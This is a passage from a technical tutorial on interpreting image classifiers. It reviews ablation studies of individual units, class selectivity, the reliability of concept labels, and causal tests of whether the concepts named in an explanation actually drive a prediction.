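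The explanations described above also work with blocks. If only a weighted sum follows the layer, a block's contribution to the class score is the sum of its directions' contributions. Rotating the axes within the block changes those separate contributions, just as rotation changed the shares of "snow" and "tree", but not the block's total.

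## Does the network depend on the units an explanation names?

If a network relies on its "snow" unit to recognise ski resorts, it should recognise them less well without that unit. Ablating the unit tests this directly, but for several years researchers disagreed about whether units with clear meanings matter to a network. Much of the disagreement arose because some experiments measured accuracy over all classes and others measured it one class at a time.

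### Selective units and overall accuracy

The dispute began with Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class. Let $\mu_{\max}$ be the unit's average activation on images of the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average over all the other classes. The unit's *class selectivity* is

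$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

which is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if only one class activates it. They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images grew.

Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks rely more on their selective units by removing units and measuring the damage to performance. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. They concluded that trying to understand networks through their highly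 selective units "may be misleading".

However, a unit can match a concept very well without being selective for a class. For example, a perfect "tree" unit in a scene classifier might have an average activation of 3 in the 150 classes that contain trees and 0 in the other 215. Its class selectivity would be only 0.42. A perfect "snow" unit that is equally active in six classes would have a selectivity of 0.97, although both labels are accurate. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for such features and that their results might not apply to them.

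### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing any one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, although it can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. Removing a "bed" unit from an AlexNet trained on scenes lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. Even a loss this large barely changes the average, because with 365 equally common classes it lowers overall accuracy by only 50/365, or 0.14 points.

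For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the worst of 365 noisy measurements will look bad partly by chance. But when Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from the same layer, the worst-affected classes lost less accuracy, even though chance inflates those results just as much.

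They also removed units in groups. For each class, they repeatedly picked the unit whose removal would reduce performance on that class most. Removing the first five units lowered performance on a class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40. Removing randomly chosen units made a negligible difference.

A unit's match with concepts also helps predict which class will be damaged most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets to make this prediction from a unit's IoU with every concept. It was right for 38.7% of the units in two other AlexNets, whereas a random guess among 365 classes would be right less than 1% of the time. The labels therefore give some information about what the network uses its units for, although the prediction was wrong for most units.

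How much a network depends on single units also varies with its training. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half the units in the last convolutional layer at each training step. This spread the information about each class over many units. Removing any one of them then did much less damage, and far fewer units matched a concept. A short list of labelled units is likely to be less useful for such a network.

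### The ski-resort experiment

Bau and colleagues ran a fuller version of the test on the VGG-16 with the airplane unit. They removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer in turn and ranked them by how much each removal reduced accuracy on "ski resort". The four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The ranking did not use the units' labels, so the labels' close fit to the class is informative.

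They then removed units in groups, without retraining the network:

| Units removed | Balanced accuracy, "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ablation reduced balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. If the network rarely mistakes another scene for a ski resort, it recognised about 63% of ski resorts before the ablation and about 7% afterwards. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the drop on new ones, so overfitting to the test images can't explain the result.

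The results were similar for the other classes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. For a typical class, the network's accuracy therefore depends on these 20 units as a group and is almost as high with them alone.

Lists this short may work less well for wider layers, since the ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues tested kept much of its accuracy without the top ten units for each class.

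Bau and colleagues also found that units among the four most important for many classes matched concepts more closely than units important to one class or none. This makes sense if the network recognizes scenes by the objects in them, because a "tree" unit helps with many kinds of scene. It may also explain why class selectivity was a poor guide to overall importance, since a unit for an object found in many scenes is not selective for any one of them. But the relationship is only a tendency, and some important units may have no good label.

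### Training networks without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected to ablation, the method behind all these results. Removing a unit from a trained network shows what happens when the other units lose one they were trained with, but it can't show whether the network had to develop a selective unit. Ablation can also miss important properties when several units duplicate each other.

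They therefore changed the training instead. Their training objective was

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\times\text{average class selectivity},$$

so that a negative $\alpha$ discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), discouraging selectivity lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and *raised* accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, the network was as accurate as an ordinary one. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 at no cost, and by a factor of about 20 for a loss of two points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

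A network could in principle satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective combinations in each layer. The highest selectivity they could find generally fell along with that of the single units, so selectivity had not simply moved to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum barely changed. Most explanations use the last layer, so even a network without selective units may still have selective directions to build an explanation from.

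These experiments show that a convolutional network can be accurate without class-selective units, and that ordinary training produces more selectivity than is useful. But the ablation results show that an ordinary network does depend on its selective units, at least for particular classes. An explanation is about one trained network, not the others that training could have produced, so the ablation results are more relevant to it. Still, other units may duplicate the one removed, so a small effect from removing it is weak evidence that its concept didn't matter.

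*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) offers a partial reconciliation, finding that class selectivity is important early in training. Selective units could therefore help a network learn even if the finished network could do without them.

In a position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos call class selectivity in single neurons a possible "red herring" and propose a stricter test. If single units matter, removing a unit that detects curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the unit's selectivity for curves. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing the direction that best represents curves should reduce accuracy more than removing any single unit. The random directions that Zhou and colleagues removed are too weak a baseline to distinguish these possibilities.

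### Choosing units by contribution

More recent experiments suggest that a unit's contribution is a better guide than its activation to whether the network depends on it. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to calculate how much each unit in a ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score for each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions to find groups of units that tend to contribute together.

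For each of the 1,000 classes, Melander and colleagues took the group most closely associated with it and removed the group's highest-weighted units. Removing 2% of the units greatly reduced accuracy on "black widow", a spider, and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected units produced a network that could recognise black widows and almost nothing else. When they formed the groups from activations instead, they had to remove more units to get the same effect. They used the same collection of photographs to find the groups and measure the damage, which may exaggerate the effects, but this applies to both kinds of group.

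Some networks depend much less on any particular units. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reconstructs an image from each unit of a convolutional classifier and ranks the units by how concentrated these reconstructions are in one region. The researchers ranked the units using a single photograph of a Birman, a breed of cat, and then removed units while the network classified other Birmans. After they removed 70% of the units, the probability of "Birman" was 0.61 if they had started with the most concentrated, 0.88 if they had started with the least concentrated, and 0.83 if they had chosen units at random. The ranking therefore identified units that matter more, even for photographs it wasn't based on. But because the probability stayed high after random removal, many units must be able to substitute for one another,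 so several very different short lists might explain the same prediction equally well.

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, found an especially clear gap between what neurons respond to and what the output depends on. They studied a vision transformer that reconstructs radar images, so the result may not apply in the same way to convolutional classifiers. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy noise, and 36 of the model's neurons responded selectively to it. Resetting these neurons to their noise-free values made the reconstruction slightly worse, so an explanation that picked the neurons with the most obvious response to speckle would have named the wrong ones. Resetting 64 other neurons, chosen by multiplying the change in each neuron's activation by its gradient, recovered 44.1% of the quality lost to noise. Choosing 64 neurons from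 the same layer by how much speckle changed their activations recovered only 29.1%.

### Activations the network never meets

An ablation can also do damage for reasons unrelated to the removed concept. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a unit's activation. The replacement *deletes* the information the unit carried, which is the effect the experiment is meant to measure. It can also cause *spoofing*, where the new value carries information that may be false or may conflict with the other units. If the "snow" unit is set to zero while other units respond to skiers and ski lifts, the later layers receive a combination that may never have occurred in training, and their output may be unreliable.

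To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average. In the language model GPT-2, this typically did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing the value and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average. So most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from spoofing.

Zeroing is probably a better choice in convolutional networks. Morcos and colleagues compared it with replacing each unit's map by its average in networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found that zeroing did significantly less damage. One likely reason is that these networks turn negative values into zeros, so later layers often receive zeros. An average activation, by contrast, indicates that a little of every removed concept is present in every photograph.

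However, a value that is normal for one unit can still be abnormal in combination with the others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for experiments that replace one unit's activation with its value from another image. Suppose that the activations of two units, for all images of a class, lie within a circle of radius 1 around the point (3, 3). One image gives (4, 3) and another gives (3, 4). Combining the first value from the first image with the second value from the second gives (4, 4), which is about 1.41 from the centre, so no image of the class produces it. The same problem arises for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, in which the units vary independently within fixed limits.

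Grant and colleagues point out that such combinations are often harmless, for instance if the next layer's weights cancel the difference. Other combinations activate parts of the network that play no role for natural images. The output may then change as the researchers expected but for a different reason, so an ablation could seem to confirm a wrong explanation. Grant and colleagues experimented mainly on language models, and it isn't clear how common these cases are in image classifiers.

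In the ski-resort experiment, strange activations alone can't easily explain why removing the 20 important units was so damaging. Setting the other 492 of the 512 units to zero creates a far stranger combination, yet it lowered accuracy on "ski resort" by only 3.7 points. The small change in overall accuracy after removing the 20 units is weaker evidence, because units for snow and mountains are mostly inactive in photographs of kitchens or offices, so zeroing them there changes little.

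The problem also disappears if only pooling and a weighted sum follow the units, because the new combination then can't distort the output of a later layer.

### From a class to one photograph

Accuracy on a class measures how many photographs the network gets right, so it can't show which units mattered for any one of them. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test photographs of each scene, so the 15-point drop for "bedroom" means that the network got about 30 fewer right. It still recognised most of the bedrooms it had recognised before, perhaps from a lamp or a window. An explanation for one of these photographs might list "bed" first, and the class result would seem to support it, even though the prediction didn't depend on that unit. A unit that is unimportant for the class as a whole may also decide the outcome for one unusual photograph.

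To find out, we have to ablate the unit while the network classifies that photograph. The test has five steps:

1. Record the predicted class, the runner-up and the *margin*, which is the difference between their scores.
2. Set the named unit to zero, run the rest of the network again and record the new margin, counting a different winner as a negative margin.
3. Repeat this with other replacement values, such as the unit's average activation and its activation map from an unrelated photograph.
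4. Do the same with units that the explanation doesn't name but that were about as active in the photograph.
5. Remove all the named units together, and then everything except them.

The named unit mattered for this prediction if replacing it lowers the margin much more than replacing the comparison units does, whichever replacement value we use. Step 5 accounts for duplicate units.

In the ski-resort example with four units, setting "snow" to zero lowers the score for "ski resort" from 3.5 to 1.1 and raises the score for "bedroom" from 0.3 to 1.8. The margin changes from 3.2 to −0.7, so the network predicts a bedroom. Setting "tree" to zero only lowers the margin to 2.6. But if we replace the activation of the "snow" unit with an average of 1 instead of zero, the margin is 0.6 and the prediction stays the same. Whether the prediction "depends" on snow is therefore partly determined by the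 replacement value we choose. In a network this simple, we don't have to run the test for a zero baseline, because the difference column in the earlier table already gives the change in the margin. The test becomes necessary when further layers follow the units.

Ablating units for a single image is already common in other contexts. Ablation-CAM, a saliency method described in *Cluster-CAM* (2023), weights each activation map by the share of the class score lost when the map is set to zero. This takes hundreds or thousands of runs per image, but testing only the few units in an explanation takes far fewer. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) records how often ablation changes the prediction and how much each ablation changes the margin between the correct class and its strongest competitor. To explain a mistake, we should instead measure the margin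 from the class the network predicted.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, show that a single prediction can depend strongly on a few units. They removed filters from an ImageNet ResNet-50, which has 22,720 convolutional filters, by setting all their weights to zero. Removing three filters corrected the prediction for a photograph of a ballpoint pen that the network had classified as a keyboard, and the average margin on other photographs stayed the same. The photographs whose margins changed most also showed pen-like objects. Removing eight filters cut accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% without affecting overall accuracy.

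They found these filters by removing a random 5% of all filters 100,000 times and fitting a score to each filter so that the scores best predicted the resulting margins. When they removed new random sets of the same size, the sums of these scores correlated with the actual margins at 0.65. Adding up the effects of removing each filter individually gave a correlation of only 0.34. Shah and colleagues removed over a thousand filters at a time, and adding up individual effects may work better for a handful of units. Still, when an explanation names four units, removing all four at once is a safer check than adding up four separate results.

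## Is the concept in the label a cause of the prediction?

Ablation shows whether a network depends on a unit, but it can't show what made the unit active, because the photograph stays the same throughout the test. If we explain a prediction of "ski resort" by pointing to a "snow" unit, we are making a claim about the snow as well as about the unit. This claim has three links:

1. The snow in the photograph makes the unit active.
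2. The unit's activation raises the class score.
3. The snow affects the score through this unit, by about as much as the unit's contribution.

Ablating a unit tests whether the unit affects the prediction, but not whether the concept in its label activates the unit. Suppose a unit responds to bright white areas, but Network Dissection labels it "snow" because nearly all the large white areas in the test images are snow. Ablating the unit makes the network miss many ski resorts, just as it would if the label were right. But if we replace the snow in a photograph with equally bright white sand, the unit's activation doesn't change, and neither does the score for "ski resort" if no other unit reacts to the difference. The network would then make the same prediction without any snow, even though it depends on the unit.

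The third link can fail even if the label is correct. In the ski-resort example with four units, the "snow" unit had an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.8, so it contributed 2.4. Suppose we replace the snow with grass. The "snow" unit falls to 0.5, the unlabelled unit falls from 4 to 1, and the other two stay the same. The score drops by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 through the "snow" unit and by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 through the unlabelled one, or 2.6 in total. The contribution of 2.4 is close to this total only by coincidence, because it includes 0.4 points that don't depend on the snow and leaves out the 0.6 points of the snow's effect that go through the unlabelled unit.

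### Labels that fit for the wrong reason

A unit's label rests on a match between its activations and a concept over a collection of test images. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all the scores used to measure this match are functions of two lists, the unit's activations on the test images and the concept's labels on the same images. If "snow" and "bright white area" appear in the same places in those images, their lists are identical and no such score can tell them apart. In practice the lists will differ a little, and the label then depends on a few images of white walls or beaches.

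The sanity checks that IoU passed don't cover this case, because they test only whether a score falls when the concept is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

A label that fits the test images might also fit them by chance. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large this risk is. They treat the test images as a random sample and ask how far a concept's measured match can be from its true match over all images of the same kind. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most $r$ for every one of the $|C|$ candidate concepts, where for IoU

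$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images that show the concept, activate the unit, or both. The winning label's true match is then at most $2r$ below the best candidate's.

With 1,000 candidate concepts, $n$ = 1,000 and a 95% guarantee, the winning label could score up to 0.15 below the best one. That gap is too large to be useful when typical IoUs lie between 0.06 and 0.29. Reducing it to 0.04 requires $n$ to be about 13,000. The bound assumes the worst case, so real labels are probably more reliable. In simulations with a rare concept that appeared in one image in a thousand, IoU needed far fewer images than scores whose accuracy depends on how many images show the concept.

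Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They draw 100 new collections from the test images at random, allowing repeats, and label the unit again with each one. They then list the most frequent labels until the list accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. A shorter list means a more stable label. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, which produced words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", probably because Network Dissection also uses the position of the activation. However, CLIP-Dissect sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection missed.

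A proof gives a minimum probability that the list contains the right concept, assuming that the right concept is among the candidates and that its true match exceeds every other candidate's by a fixed margin. The second assumption excludes the snow example, in which the two concepts match almost equally well. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images.

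Neither result can rule out a label that is consistently wrong. Yan and colleagues open with the example of a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. An explanation might attribute a diagnosis to a "lung opacity" unit that actually responds to markings one hospital puts on its images. If those markings accompany opacity throughout the test images, the label will match the unit well and stay stable across runs, and more images from the same source won't reveal the mistake.

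### Testing a label on new images

One way to test for such a coincidence is to make images of the concept and see whether the unit responds. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this with an image generator in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. They keep only units with a clear preference, meaning those whose activation on the top 1% of images is at least ten times their median. They then group the image patches that activate each unit most strongly and use CLIP to propose labels for every group. The generator draws pictures of each label, and the *activation rate* is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more than 99% of ordinary test images do.

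One unit in a ResNet-18 had two proposed labels, one about a small round beard and one about a curly, dense coat. Their activation rates were 26% and 98%, so only the coat label was kept. Across a ResNet-50, the average rate was 86% for the labels that Ji and colleagues kept and 58% for those from CLIP-Dissect. Part of this difference arises because Ji and colleagues drop labels with below-average rates before averaging. Without the verification step, their average was 73%. The test also depends on the generator. The average fell to 75% for a network trained on satellite images, which the generator draws poorly.

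Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, labelled the 64 units of a late, non-convolutional layer in a scene classifier and tested each label on photographs found by searching Google Images for it. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of its photographs activated the unit, and 32 of the 64 passed. For 29 of these, the unit was also significantly more active on photographs of its own concept than of other concepts.

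The three exceptions show why the first test is too easy. One unit labelled "cars" was active on 97.5% of the car photographs, but its average activation was only slightly higher on cars (1.66) than on everything else (1.59). A unit that is active on almost any picture will pass a test that uses only pictures of the labelled concept. The activation rate of Ji and colleagues has the same weakness, though their high threshold makes it less severe. The activation rate also can't distinguish a correct label from one that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a "pet" unit.

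Generating new pictures of snow doesn't settle the earlier example either, because generated snow is as white as real snow. We need pictures that contain one of the two concepts without the other.

### Changing the concept in the photograph

Zaigrajew and colleagues came closer to this when they checked some of LINE's labels. They took photographs that strongly activate a unit and prompted an image-editing model to remove the labelled object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. When the model removed a volcano or a steam train, the matching unit's activation fell to nearly zero. Removing or altering a barometer lowered another unit's activation by less.

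Other edits failed. For two of the units, the editing model sometimes left part of the object in place. For a third unit, it changed unrelated things, and in one of six photographs the activation rose after the edit. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the originals, which may itself lower activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore recommend checking the edits by eye. An artefact can cause a fall in activation, and if the activation doesn't fall, the label may be wrong or the edit may not have worked.

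Even a perfect removal doesn't identify the cause, because it takes away everything about the object at once. When the volcano disappears, so do its conical shape, its smoke and its colours. To find out which of these the unit detects, we have to change one and keep the others. For the "snow" unit, four versions of the photograph are enough:

| Version of the photograph | Activation if the unit detects snow | Activation if it detects bright white areas |
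|---|---|---|
| Sunlit snow (original) | 3 | 3 |
| Dark grass instead of snow | 0 | 0 |
| White sand instead of snow | 0 | 3 |
| Snow in deep shade | 3 | 0 |

Only the last two versions distinguish the hypotheses, because the first two, which correspond to removing the object, fit both. The test works only for alternatives that somebody has thought of, and a unit for a smooth texture might need a fifth version.

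Covering part of a photograph with a plain square avoids the risks of an editing model, but the square looks unnatural. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues used such squares in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) to test how well people understand what activates a unit. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit of GoogLeNet. They then saw two copies of another photograph, each with a square in a different place, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. One square lay where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least, so the difference in activation between the copies was as large as possible.

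People chose correctly about 67% of the time with artificial images of the kind used in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They did equally well with ordinary photographs and reached 60% with no reference images, where guessing would give 50%. Supporters of artificial images had expected them to isolate causes better than photographs, which nearly always show a dog's eyes together with the rest of its face. The experiment didn't test written labels, but people often name units by looking at pictures like these. The results suggest that people learn only a little from such pictures about which part of a scene is needed to activate a unit.

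### Where a feature is active and what activates it

The problem is worse for sparse autoencoder features in vision transformers. People usually interpret such a feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active. But a transformer's attention layers mix information from the whole image, so a late layer's output at one patch can depend mainly on other patches.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature they call "despair". In one picture it is most active on a patch of empty floor, which would suggest a very different name. They used a version of relevance propagation to explain the feature's activation and found that it came from patches showing spilled pills. The feature seems to need the pills together with a frowning face.

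They then tested whether this method finds the right patches. Starting from a blank image, they inserted patches of the original in order of importance and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered faster when they ranked the patches by relevance than by the feature's own activation, though the improvement was smaller for features that are already active in the right place. Relevance propagation also did better than three other attribution methods, including integrated gradients.

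Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features of each layer to see how many were misplaced. Misplaced features were rare in the early layers and most common in layer 22, where they made up about 14%. This count depends on the researchers' own judgement of which features are misplaced. The insertion test also shows only which patches can activate the feature on an otherwise blank image, not whether the pills, their colour or something being scattered on the floor causes the activation.

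Convolutional networks have a milder form of the problem. Each filter takes input only from neighbouring positions, but a position in a late layer depends on an area of the image much larger than the block of pixels it represents. A "bed" unit that is active on a pillow may be responding to the headboard behind it.

### Necessary and sufficient concepts

Even if every unit has a correct label, we still need to define what it means for a concept to cause an individual prediction. A concept is *necessary* for a prediction if removing the concept and changing nothing else would make the network choose another class. *Sufficient* has two meanings in this literature. A concept is sufficient to *keep* a prediction if the network still makes it when only that concept remains. It is sufficient to *produce* a prediction if adding the concept to an image that lacks it makes the network choose the class.

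A concept can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, and vice versa. Suppose a photograph shows snow and a ski lift. If the network needs only one of them to predict "ski resort", each is sufficient and neither is necessary. If it needs both, each is necessary, but neither is sufficient to keep the prediction when the other is removed. Adding snow to a photograph that already shows a lift would still be sufficient to produce the prediction.

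#### Adding a concept

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, use the second meaning of "sufficient". Write $C=1$ if the concept is present and $Y=1$ if the network predicts the class. The *probability of sufficiency* is

$$P\big(Y_{\mathrm{do}(C=1)}=1\;\big|\;C=0,\,Y=0\big).$$

The part after the bar describes the observed image, which has neither the concept nor the prediction. The expression $\mathrm{do}(C=1)$ means that we add the concept ourselves instead of finding an image that already has it. The formula gives the probability that adding the concept would have produced the prediction. If adding snow changes the prediction to "ski resort" for 70 of 100 equally plausible versions of a green hillside, the probability of sufficiency is 0.7.

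To calculate this, Bjøru and colleagues need two models besides the classifier. The first is a causal model of the concepts, which specifies how a change in one affects the others. For example, changing the season to winter might add snow and remove the leaves from the trees. The second generates an image from a list of concepts and all the details that the list leaves out. They change a concept, use the causal model to update the others, generate the new image and run the classifier on it. They demonstrated this with classifiers of celebrity portraits.

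The method changes the image, not the network's units, so it tests a concept's overall effect on the prediction without showing which unit carries that effect. Its answers depend on both the image model and the causal model being right. If the image model always makes snow bright white, the method will attribute the effect of whiteness to snow. The causal model must also include every common cause of its concepts. If the causal model is only partly known, Bjøru and colleagues propose reporting a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

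#### Erasing sets of concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, work inside the network instead. They split it into an encoder, which turns the image into activations $\mathbf{z}$, and a head $h$, which turns the activations into a class $k$. Let $\mathbf{z}\setminus X$ stand for the activations after erasing every concept in a set $X$, and let $V$ be the full vocabulary of concepts. Then

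$$X\text{ is sufficient if } h\big(\mathbf{z}\setminus(V\setminus X)\big)=k,\qquad X\text{ is necessary if } h(\mathbf{z}\setminus X)\neq k.$$

The first condition keeps only the concepts in $X$, and the second erases only those. In each case the aim is to find *minimal* sets, from which no concept can be left out. In the photograph with snow and a lift, where either is enough for the prediction, the minimal sufficient sets are {snow} and {lift}, and the only minimal necessary set is {snow, lift}. Erasing one concept at a time would find no necessary concept.

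One method gets a direction for each concept from CLIP's representation of sentences about it, and learns a linear map between CLIP's representation and the classifier's. One of its three ways of erasing a concept makes the smallest change to the activations that removes their component along that concept's direction and keeps the amounts of all the other concepts in the vocabulary the same. For one set of ship photographs, "harbour" alone was sufficient for the prediction, which suggests that the classifier relied partly on the background.

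The erasure test assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction, that the translation to and from CLIP is accurate, and that erasing a concept leaves everything else alone. The last assumption can fail. With a VGG19, one erasure method often changed the prediction before erasing anything, because it begins by rebuilding the activations from a few concepts. If the vocabulary includes "snow" but not "bright white area", erasing snow may also remove the whiteness.

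The quick conditions above also rely on what Canizales and colleagues call *monotonicity*, the assumption that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. Without it, they would have to test every combination of the remaining concepts, which is impossible for the 150 to 300 concepts they use. They report evidence that the assumption holds for their networks, but it isn't always true. In the four-unit example, if we treat each unit as a concept and keep only "tree", the scores are 0.6 for "ski resort" and 0 for "bedroom", so "tree" passes the test for sufficiency. Restoring "bed" changes the scores to 0.3 and 0.6, and the network predicts a bedroom.

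A prediction also rarely has just one minimal sufficient or necessary set. For photographs of cars that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, one search found an average of 548 minimal sufficient sets and 1,602 minimal necessary sets per image. With a different way of erasing concepts, the same search found averages of 92 and 56. Canizales and colleagues therefore count which sets recur across many images of a class. Anyone explaining the prediction for a single photograph has to choose among many sets that all meet the definition.

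#### Training concepts to carry the effect

The methods so far don't measure the third link, the share of a concept's effect that goes through a particular part of the network. *Mediation analysis*, which comes from fields such as economics and epidemiology, measures this share. It divides the total effect of a change into an *indirect effect*, which passes through an intermediate variable called a mediator, and the effect that goes by other routes. When we replaced the snow with grass, the total effect was 2.6, the indirect effect through the "snow" unit was 2.0, and the other 0.6 went through the unlabelled unit.

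*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses mediation analysis to train a network as well as to test it. The method keeps an existing network's encoder and adds a part that produces one small vector per concept. The vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can show what form the concept takes. A new head computes the output from these vectors alone, so no information can bypass the concepts.

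Their training objective adds three penalties for the way concepts affect the output:

- *Necessity*: changing the vector of an absent concept to that of a present one should not change the output.
- *Sufficiency*: the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
- *Independence*: the contributions of all the concepts should add up to the total change in the output.

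"Necessity" usually concerns removing a concept that is present, but it has a different meaning here. The necessity penalty also works against the sufficiency penalty, because switching on a concept that contributes to the output when present should normally change the output.

For a simulated aircraft that follows another, the vectors of the concepts that were present carried 94.5% of the effect on the output, compared with 88.1% without the three penalties. An older design predicted its concepts nearly as accurately, but the present concepts carried only 50.0% of the effect. We'd expect that share if the effect were split among the concepts at random, since exactly two of the four are present at any time. When Rountree and colleagues made 10% of the concept labels wrong during training, the share carried by the present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, while the accuracy of the concept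 predictions hardly changed. A network can therefore predict concepts correctly without using them as an explanation would suggest.

They found a similar gap on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as a yellow belly. Present attributes carried 91.3% of the effect in their design and 41.6% in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, which also predicts concepts first and derives the class from them. Neither network used the three penalties, so the difference comes from the design. The measure also suits their design, which represents absent concepts by vectors close to zero, so setting one to exactly zero can hardly change the output. A low share isn't always a fault, since a network can use the absence of a concept as evidence.

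As Rountree and colleagues make clear, all these effects run from the concept vectors to the output, not from the image to the output. The link from the image to the concept vectors rests only on how accurately the network predicts the concept labels. In the bird data set, every bird of a species has the same attribute labels, so a network could recognise the species first and infer the yellow belly from it, even in a photograph where the belly is hidden. The method also explains the new head instead of the original classifier's head, so it is more useful for building a network than for explaining an existing one.

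### How duplicate units hide a cause

Ablation can also make a real cause look unnecessary. Suppose two units respond to snow and either is enough for a score of 1, as with the snout and ear units earlier. Ablating one leaves the score at 1, but replacing the snow with grass switches off both units and lowers the score to 0, so snow is necessary for the score.

Mediation analysis has the same difficulty. We can keep the snowy photograph and give the first unit the value it has without snow. The score stays at 1, so the indirect effect through this unit appears to be 0. Or we can start from the photograph with grass and give the first unit the value it has with snow. The score rises from 0 to 1, so the whole effect appears to go through the unit. The first calculation tests whether the unit is necessary for the effect, and the second tests whether it is sufficient. In their evaluation of the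 aircraft network, Rountree and colleagues average over all orders in which the parts can change, which would give each unit in our example 0.5.

Duplicates are probably common. Of the 32 labels that Sen Sarma and colleagues confirmed, six were "snowy_mountain", which is nearly the name of one of the network's ten classes. Ablating one of these units might do little even if the network relies heavily on snowy mountains. A safer procedure is to edit the concept in the photograph, note every unit whose activation changes, and ablate those units together. The units don't need to have the same label, or any label.

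*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) turns the idea of testing groups into a statistical procedure. The procedure tests whether a unit's activations carry information about the correct output that the rest of the layer doesn't provide. Two duplicate "snow" units would each fail this test because the other provides the same information, but they could pass as a pair. The procedure therefore arranges the units in a tree, with strongly correlated units on the same branch. It tests the whole layer first, then tests smaller groups only within groups that pass, and it limits the probability of even one false discovery in the entire tree.

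*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* mainly applies its test to a convolutional network that predicts the activity of DNA from its sequence, but the test doesn't depend on the type of input. When the test uses activations, a positive result shows that a group contains useful information, which the network may not use. To find the groups that the network uses, the paper replaces the activations with relevance scores from Concept Relevance Propagation.

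## Can units explain a prediction by what is absent from the image?

A missing object can be good evidence. A photograph without a bed is less likely to show a bedroom, and a classifier can use this. The ranked list that Zhou and colleagues proposed can't show such evidence, because an inactive unit's contribution, $w_n x_n$, is zero whatever its weight.

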